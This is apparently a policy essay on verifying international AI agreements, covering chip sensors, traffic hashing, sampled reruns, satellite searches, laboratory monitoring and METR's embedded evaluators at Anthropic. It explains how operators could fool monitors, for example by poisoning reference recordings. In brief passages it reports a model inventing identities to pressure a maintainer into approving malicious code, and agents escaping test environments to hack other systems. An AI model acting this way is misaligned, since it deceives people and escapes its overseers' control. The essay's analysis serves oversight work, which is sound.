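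Sensors on individual chips can detect cheating within seconds. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it idling and doing permitted work. A program trained on those recordings flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted jobs, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The program needed no examples of cheating, so monitors wouldn't have to predict how a developer might cheat.

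But one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 chips. Monitors would have to ignore single alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once. The experiment also used only one tiny model, while a commercial datacentre runs many kinds of work, and monitors would have to record all of them first.

The operator could also sabotage those first recordings. Kimpson set the alarm's threshold using 340 five-second recordings of permitted work. Adding 18 recordings of training, a minute and a half in total, made the program miss one kind of hidden training completely, and it still raised no alarms on permitted work. Monitors therefore can't rely on a silent alarm to mean that no training is happening. They need to be present when the operator makes the reference recordings, and to test the alarm later with disguised training of their own.

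An electricity meter on the main supply shows how busy the site is and perhaps when a model is being trained there. Sensors close to a chip could reveal more, since researchers have worked out the structure of AI models from a chip's magnetic emissions.

### Recording the network traffic

A meter might show that a site is training a model, but not which one. To identify the model, monitors need a record of the data going in and out. This is difficult because the data includes the developer's secrets and its customers' conversations.

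*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes solving this with hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single letter of the file changes the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. Devices on every cable between the datacentre and the outside world would calculate hashes of all the traffic. The monitors would keep the hashes, while the data stayed with the operator. If monitors later asked about a particular moment, the operator would have to produce data that matched the hash, so it couldn't falsify what had been sent or received.

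The operator also needs to know that the monitors' equipment sends the monitors only hashes. The cable carrying the hashes would pass through an optical splitter, giving the operator a copy of the signal to check. An operator might try to smuggle out secret results in the timing of its data packets or in little-used parts of their labels. The device would prevent this by retiming the packets and overwriting those parts of the labels with random numbers that both sides had helped to generate.

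Hashes expose almost nothing except the amount and timing of traffic. The device is still only a design, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would catch only results that leave the site, so a developer could train a forbidden model and use it inside the same building, as long as what it sent out looked ordinary. Devices on the cables between chips would help detect this, but they would have to handle far more data.

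Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler measure that would prevent some violations instead of recording them. Monitors could split a datacentre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers, but not the huge volumes of data that chips exchange during a large training run. If each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, one group working alone would take about 62 years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, and monitors would need to see the cables but none of the code.

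### Rerunning samples of declared work

The hashes prove that the operator hasn't changed its records. To check whether the records were true in the first place, monitors would pick some jobs at random and have a separate computer run them again. If the operator said a job answered customers' questions with an approved model, the same model given the same questions should produce the same answers.

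*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, suggests running the same checks on several machines from different suppliers and comparing the results, since neither side would trust a computer built by the other. The machines would stay at the monitored site, disconnected from any outside network. Monitors would receive only an answer in a format agreed beforehand, such as "match" or "no match", and the machines would then wipe their memories.

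Sampling works well against large violations. Suppose a developer secretly used a whole datacentre for 29 days, about 8% of the year, and reported false jobs for that time. If monitors reran 60 randomly chosen moments of chip time from that year, they would have a 99% chance of hitting at least one of the false ones. Inspectors at Votkinsk had worse odds of finding a single disguised missile, because a big training run is spread over tens of millions of chip-hours. Small violations are harder to catch. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that monitors would need 3,200 samples for a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsified 0.1% of its records.

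These odds hold only if rerunning a false job always exposes it. In practice, AI systems often give slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, and a cheating operator could attribute a mismatch to this variation. The working draft points out that a cosmic ray striking a chip can also cause a mismatch. It proposes that both sides agree in advance on a series of increasingly revealing checks, which would end by attributing the mismatch to either a fault or cheating.

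Progress on verification depends on a very small field. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop of about 40 people, which he calls the first AI treaty verification workshop of its kind. The attendees were still planning small demonstrations and were short of money and engineers.

### How long would a hidden training run take?

The length of a hidden training run determines how much time monitors have to catch it. The United States once required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A run of that size would take 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

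The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take. The power figures are based on an assumed 1 kilowatt or so per chip, including its share of the supporting equipment.

| Chips | Power | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
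| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The assumed speed is about 40% of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast in the same number format. At the same efficiency, 10,000 of them would need about 130 days for 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and 100,000 would need about 13 days. Training in a less precise format might cut these times by up to half.

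The same calculation applies to a declared site with a power meter. If an operator with 100,000 H100s could hide work equal to 41% of the site's capacity from the meter, it could finish a secret run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 70 days. If monitors could also rerun the declared work and so cut the hidden share to 6%, the run would take about 16 months. These estimates assume that measurements of A100s apply to newer chips and much larger sites, which nobody has shown.

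### Finding undeclared sites

None of these instruments can monitor an undeclared building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find datacentres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. They rely largely on one automated classifier, which recognised every datacentre in its sample except four, all below that size.

Cooling equipment makes large sites easier to spot than small ones. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. At 1 megawatt, the equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 chips fits inside a shipping container. For very large sites, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that images could show where construction progress didn't match companies' announcements, but they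 can't show the chips indoors.

An undeclared site too small for satellites to find would need most of a year or longer to exceed a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some proposals set much lower caps. The agreement to postpone superintelligence would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which 1,000 hidden chips could exceed in a month. Faster chips make sites harder to find because the same computing power fits into a smaller building. A government could also hide a large site deliberately, and Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

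Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips than search for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. New chips are easier to follow, because one company in Taiwan makes nearly all of the advanced processors and only three companies make the memory they need. If monitors tracked chips from those factories onward, the number of untraced chips would stop growing, and those chips would slowly wear out and become outdated.

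### A standing presence or regular visits?

A developer can build a lead in the gaps between visits. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubles about every 3.6 months. If a cheating developer kept up that pace between visits while its rival stood still, its lead would double every 3.6 months. The right-hand column shows a slower pace for comparison.

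| Time until monitors catch the cheat | Growth if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.05 times | 1.02 times |
| One month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Three months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| Six months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |

The calculation assumes that the developer starts cheating just after a visit and that the next visit is certain to expose it. If each quarterly visit had only a 50% chance of exposing the cheating, it would last six months on average. On the other hand, the developer probably couldn't match the pace of the whole industry in secret, with fewer chips and no help from its rivals' discoveries.

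Task length is also an imperfect measure of a lead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the choice of analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that the task lengths were much less certain. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest, and that the gap is widening. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. The left-hand column is therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

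Quarterly visits would also leave time for three 29-day training runs between inspections. Surprise visits would help, but if they came at random, once every three months on average, a developer would still have about a 73% chance of finishing a 29-day run before the next visit. Sealed records could reveal the run afterwards, but the developer would already have the model.

Sensors would detect cheating sooner than either visiting or resident monitors, so a standing presence would be more useful for maintaining the sensors and following up their alarms than for speeding up detection. If daily power checks raised a false alarm at one site in every thousand, 300 sites would produce about two false alarms a week. Resident monitors could investigate each one the same day, whereas a visiting team might have to wait for visas.

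The working draft on low-trust verification proposes automating inspection as far as possible, partly to protect secrets. But it also calls for continuous monitoring of the people who enter the building, the devices they touch, and the cables of the monitoring equipment. This suggests a small resident team that guards the instruments and rarely, if ever, looks at the developer's screens.

### Watching research in a laboratory

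At a laboratory, monitors would depend more on people and documents than they would at a datacentre. They could interview researchers separately and compare their answers, read research plans and project records, and give staff a confidential way to report violations. They could also compare the plans with the datacentre's records. If a team had planned only small tests but its use of chips had tripled, monitors could ask it to explain the increase.

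*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes interviews and whistleblower programmes among six largely independent layers of verification. Both need little new technology, so governments could introduce them quickly. It is unclear how well they would work, because people hiding cheating might lie convincingly in interviews, and everyone who knows about it might stay loyal. An employee who reported cheating to foreign monitors might also face a treason charge at home.

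A secret project is easier to expose when more people know about it. If 50 people knew and each had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 64%. If only five people knew, it would be 10%.

Better algorithms are harder to monitor than chips because an idea takes up no space and uses no power. A researcher can explain one in an email or simply remember it. The experiments that test it can also be small. A test on 100 chips for a day uses about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, nearly 30,000 times less than a cap of 10<sup>26</sup>. It would also fall below 10<sup>22</sup>, the level at which monitoring would start under the agreement to postpone superintelligence. Monitors who did see the test might not recognise its importance, since many experiments fail and even the researchers may not know which will matter.

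AI-run research makes this even harder. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes METR's view that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic. If AI agents do most of the work, a secret project needs fewer people, which leaves monitors with fewer potential whistleblowers. The agents' power use would not look suspicious either. An AI model designing a better training method uses chips in much the same way as one answering a customer, so a system that looks for hidden training would miss it. The working draft describes this kind of cheating, in which a developer uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose, as the hardest to detect.

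In one respect, though, AI agents are easier to watch than people, because everything they write passes through a computer that can record it. Monitors could never read it all, but Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might check sensitive material and report only its conclusion. They also suggest building AI systems that refuse to help break an agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

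### Is it enough to monitor datacentres?

The case for monitoring only datacentres is that even the best idea needs chips to become a powerful, widely used model. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. If monitors accounted for nearly all of the world's advanced chips, they could stay out of the laboratories, and developers would risk exposing fewer secrets.

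The objection is that better algorithms gradually make any cap on computing too high. Suppose negotiators set the cap at a tenth of the computing that a dangerous model would need. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, developers could build that model within the cap after about three years and four months. If AI-run research made efficiency double every four months, that would take about 13 months.

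Datacentre monitoring is therefore probably enough to verify a cap on large training runs, provided that the parties can lower the cap quickly and track most chips. To verify a ban on AI-run research, monitors would also need to check what the AI systems are working on. Equipment at the datacentre could do some of this checking by rerunning samples of the systems' work, without foreign inspectors in the laboratory. As AI takes over more of the research, more of that research will happen on chips that such equipment could check.

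Laboratory monitors would still help judge when to lower the cap, because they could find out how efficient the newest algorithms are. Those figures would also show which developer was ahead, so a neutral team could collect them from every developer and announce only the new cap. Even then, a developer that knew its own efficiency might guess from a sudden reduction that a rival had made a breakthrough.

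## How much outside access do AI developers and governments accept today?

In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used Anthropic's internal data to work out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Laboratory monitors would need roughly the same figures before they could recommend a lower training cap. METR called the access unprecedented, but Anthropic had chosen METR, could refuse its requests and decided how much of its evidence to make public.

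### What METR saw and what it could publish

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models for free. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it received, which included the compute used for different kinds of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

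METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details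 of possible bottlenecks.

Anthropic's reason is believable, and it reflects the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, where the evidence that would convince a rival would also help that rival. But METR's question required more disclosure than most treaty monitors would need. Showing how fast a company is progressing reveals a good deal about its methods, whereas a monitor could confirm in one sentence that no training run exceeded a cap. The redactions are therefore a bad sign for monitoring laboratories, but a much weaker one for monitoring datacentres.

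A different episode matters more for datacentres. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check was probably the closest METR's plans came to a treaty inspection. Under a treaty, the host's rival would want to know why the check had stopped.

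The public still learned something from this access. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report. According to Brinsa, the central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The public wording wasn't false, but a rival government would have wanted the private version.

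### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR was supplying a team of the resident evaluators Amodei had promised. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company can't veto the evaluators' conclusions but can require them to leave out some sensitive findings.

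Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't remove their supervisors.

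METR's account of an earlier project partly supports the criticism. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and information about how they monitored those models. No company could block the report, but each could leave without public notice until it approved the release of its private information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR also admits that it relies on good relationships with companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Peacekeepers who needed a host's permission to patrol had a similar reason to soften their reports.

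But METR hasn't yet lost access because of its criticism. In May 2026 METR (2026) said that another of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic invited METR in again that August. Anthropic is only one company, though, and it wants a reputation for safety. A developer with more to hide would be less likely to invite METR at all.

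Short visits have also been productive. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A pair from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR hasn't verified this. A resident team could verify such fixes after the initial tests.

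Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verification is premature, because companies don't make standard safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. This is a good reason to be sceptical of an auditor who certifies that a model is safe. It applies much less to a claim such as "this site holds 40,000 chips", which an inspector can disprove if it is false.

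### What governments can demand

Most government testing also depends on an invitation from the developer. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, described its work with the US standards agency as a collaborative partnership in which Anthropic kept full autonomy over whether and when to release its models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. Its tests can reveal alarming behaviour. In one, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. But the institute gets its models from developers, so it can't discover one that a developer keeps secret.

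The European Union has the only current arrangement under which foreign officials can compel a frontier developer to give them access. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access that includes source code. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An American developer can't end this oversight by withdrawing its consent, though it could stop selling in Europe.

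The Commission has weaker powers inside laboratories, where a race would mostly take place. The act largely exempts research on models that aren't yet on the market, and it doesn't station officials on site. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, a developer could run a forbidden project for months without the Commission having any right to inspect it.

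The White House accord of September 2026 relies on voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, but minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know the standards those auditors may have to apply.

The table compares the main arrangements with the kind of international presence proposed for AI.

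| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsiders | What they see | How long they stay | What they may publish | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment | Anthropic | Internal data, interviews | Eleven weeks | Conclusions, with redacted evidence | Anthropic |
| METR's embedded team | Anthropic | Much of what employees see | Open-ended | Conclusions, with some redactions | Anthropic |
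| US and UK government testing | Developer and government agree | Mainly the models | One test at a time | Varies by agreement | Either side |
| European Commission | The Commission | Documents, models, source code | One investigation at a time | Findings without trade secrets | The Commission, unless the developer leaves the market |
| International monitors (proposed) | Rival states or a joint body | Chips and records, perhaps research | Continuously | Whatever the mandate allows | The host, at the cost of alarming its rival |

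No existing arrangement lets a rival government help choose the outsiders or gives it a right to see their findings. The arrangements do show that a frontier developer can work with outsiders on site, and future monitors could draw on people who know what to inspect.

### What the United States and China have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The agreement concerns communication, as Axios describes it in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An incident channel lets a government explain an accident before its rival assumes the worst. Fortna thinks providing such explanations may be the most useful thing observers do. But here the explanation comes from the government that had the accident, and no neutral observer confirms it.

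Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he gave no details. China's account, reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

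None of these public accounts mentions verification or inspectors. A promise of human control would also be a poor commitment to inspect first, because an observer could watch an officer approve every target an AI system suggests and still not know whether the officer had considered any of them.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which the government published in October 2023, calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. It also insists on respect for national sovereignty and doesn't suggest that foreigners should do the monitoring, so a Chinese negotiator could cite it for or against an inspection agreement.

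### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for going further is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes superintelligence could lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries and be the first members of an executive council. Any set of chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

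At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips in those facilities. The drafters hope that controls built into the chips will later allow fewer intrusive visits. To find undeclared chips, governments would combine supply records, intelligence, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. The United States and China could also keep checking each other independently, so neither would have to rely entirely on the coalition's inspectors.

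The agreement would restrict research as well as training. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research, which makes interviewing them more practical. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized training runs allowed under the agreement used only methods from an approved list. A new method would be evidence of forbidden research, even if inspectors hadn't observed the research itself. This check wouldn't expose a developer that saved its discoveries until the agreement ended.

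The drafters concede that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this, and they propose stages leading up to the full agreement. If a country was found to be building superintelligence, the coalition would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could escalate to disrupting the project. Because monitors' reports might lead to sabotage or worse, their hosts would be much more nervous than those at Votkinsk were.

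### A joint laboratory

A joint US–China laboratory would reduce the need for monitoring, because researchers from both countries would build the most advanced models together. Neither side would have to infer the other's work from power meters and interviews. Both countries would also receive each result at the same time, so the laboratory's discoveries would give neither a head start.

But the two governments would still need monitors and chip counts outside the laboratory, because each would have a strong incentive to copy the laboratory's discoveries into a secret national project. That project could then start from the frontier instead of having to catch up. The governments would also have given each other far more knowledge than inspectors could, and they would have to decide who controlled the finished models and what happened to them if the partnership broke down.

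A joint laboratory is therefore better suited to a pact that already works than to two rivals that do not yet trust each other. The superintelligence draft places the idea at a similar stage, listing a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting its restrictions. A smaller laboratory that worked only on verification and safety tests would risk much less. It would give researchers from both countries practice working together without requiring either government to hand over its best models.

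### Sovereignty and spying

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A government unwilling to let foreigners use a model is unlikely to want Chinese officials to inspect the computers that trained it. Chinese leaders would have similar objections to American inspectors.

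Supporters of monitoring reply that a state exercises its sovereignty when it agrees to limits, and that both superpowers admitted inspectors to their missile plants when they thought the bargain worthwhile. The European example also supports their case, since American companies already accept some foreign oversight in return for customers. But this precedent is weaker than it looks, because a government deciding about national security won't weigh oversight against sales as a company does.

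The spying problem is worse when a developer works for its own country's military. CFR also cites reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence service, to help conduct offensive cyber operations. A Chinese inspector in Anthropic's offices might see plans for an attack on China. American officials couldn't allow that, and Chinese officials would have the same concern about American inspectors at any Chinese developer that worked with the army.

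Even private evaluators attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses.

METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Such rules limit the damage from one careless employee or one stolen laptop, but they are unlikely to stop a determined intelligence service. This is another reason for an inspectorate to leave raw data with the developer.

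### Competitive harm and entrenchment

Some Americans object that any pause would waste their country's lead. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, that they have substantially more compute than China, and that their main task is to avoid squandering this advantage. On this view, an inspector who explained an American training method to a Chinese company would do lasting harm even if both sides kept the agreement.

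The draft agreement estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused, and monitors could confirm it, the American lead would last longer. Preserving that lead would require the monitors not to reveal the methods that created it, and would give China an obvious reason to ask for something in return.

The objection that an agreement would entrench today's leaders is harder to answer. The draft would forbid new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, far below the largest runs of 2024, but would let people keep using existing AI. Companies that had already trained larger models could therefore keep them, while nobody else would be allowed to match them. A university or start-up would need permission to gather more than a small rack of chips, under rules that the US and Chinese governments could largely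 write together.

The drafters say that a small council can act quickly, that it could admit other powerful states later, and that countries could join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure. Access to someone else's AI is useful, but it doesn't give a country the right to build its own. A cap at or above today's best models would be fairer, because laggards could catch up while the leaders stood still, but it would also leave more dangerous models within everyone's reach. Negotiators worried about entrenchment might instead require the leaders to switch off, or share access to, any model above the cap.

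### Steps that don't need a treaty

Governments could begin with their existing dialogue. IFP recommends that the United States use these talks to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical skills for verification together. Governments could take both steps without admitting inspectors, and would be better prepared to admit them afterwards.

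Congress could find out what the redactions conceal by subpoenaing Anthropic and reading METR's full report, as Mowshowitz suggests. The Decoder reports that Amodei wants a law requiring qualified outsiders to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and a government agency with the power to block unacceptable models. Under such a law, a developer could no longer dismiss its examiner. This would reassure Americans more than the Chinese government, which has no more reason to trust an American agency than an American company.

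An evaluator could help foreign readers almost immediately by publishing a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters a word) of its unredacted report and leaving the report itself in a safe at the company. If a government or court later obtained the report, everyone could check that it was the original. This would deter the company from quietly rewriting awkward evidence, without revealing any of it to competitors now.

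Nuclear testing offers a precedent for letting scientists begin monitoring before diplomats finish negotiating. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place earthquake sensors near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and American scientists were working there that summer. Two years later each government let the other's experts measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. Two treaties limiting such explosions, signed in the 1970s, came into force in 1990. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms surely mattered more than the sensors, but the experiments let negotiators argue about measurements that both sides had watched being made.

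Reciprocal visits to AI datacentres could follow the same path. Each country might choose an older commercial site that did no military work, and let ten engineers from the other spend a week counting a sample of its chips and fitting a power meter. The engineers would learn little about frontier AI, but they would find out how long visas took, which instruments customs officers held up and how often an honest host refused access. Knowing how often honest hosts refused would help both governments interpret later refusals.

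A trial site in a third country could test how well monitors detect forbidden training. Renting 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $17.5 million a year. One team would run ordinary commercial work there and secretly add forbidden training at times known only to a referee. A joint team of Chinese and American monitors would try to catch it. If the monitors caught eight of ten hidden runs, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%, which would barely help a government that needed at least 50%. If they caught 40 of 50, the range would narrow to about 67% to 89%.

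The teams should also swap roles, since each government will want to know how well its own people can hide. A trial couldn't show whether a powerful host would lock the monitors out in a crisis, but it would replace guesses about the detection rate with a measurement that both governments had helped make. If the monitors did badly, it would be much better to find out at a rented site than under a treaty.
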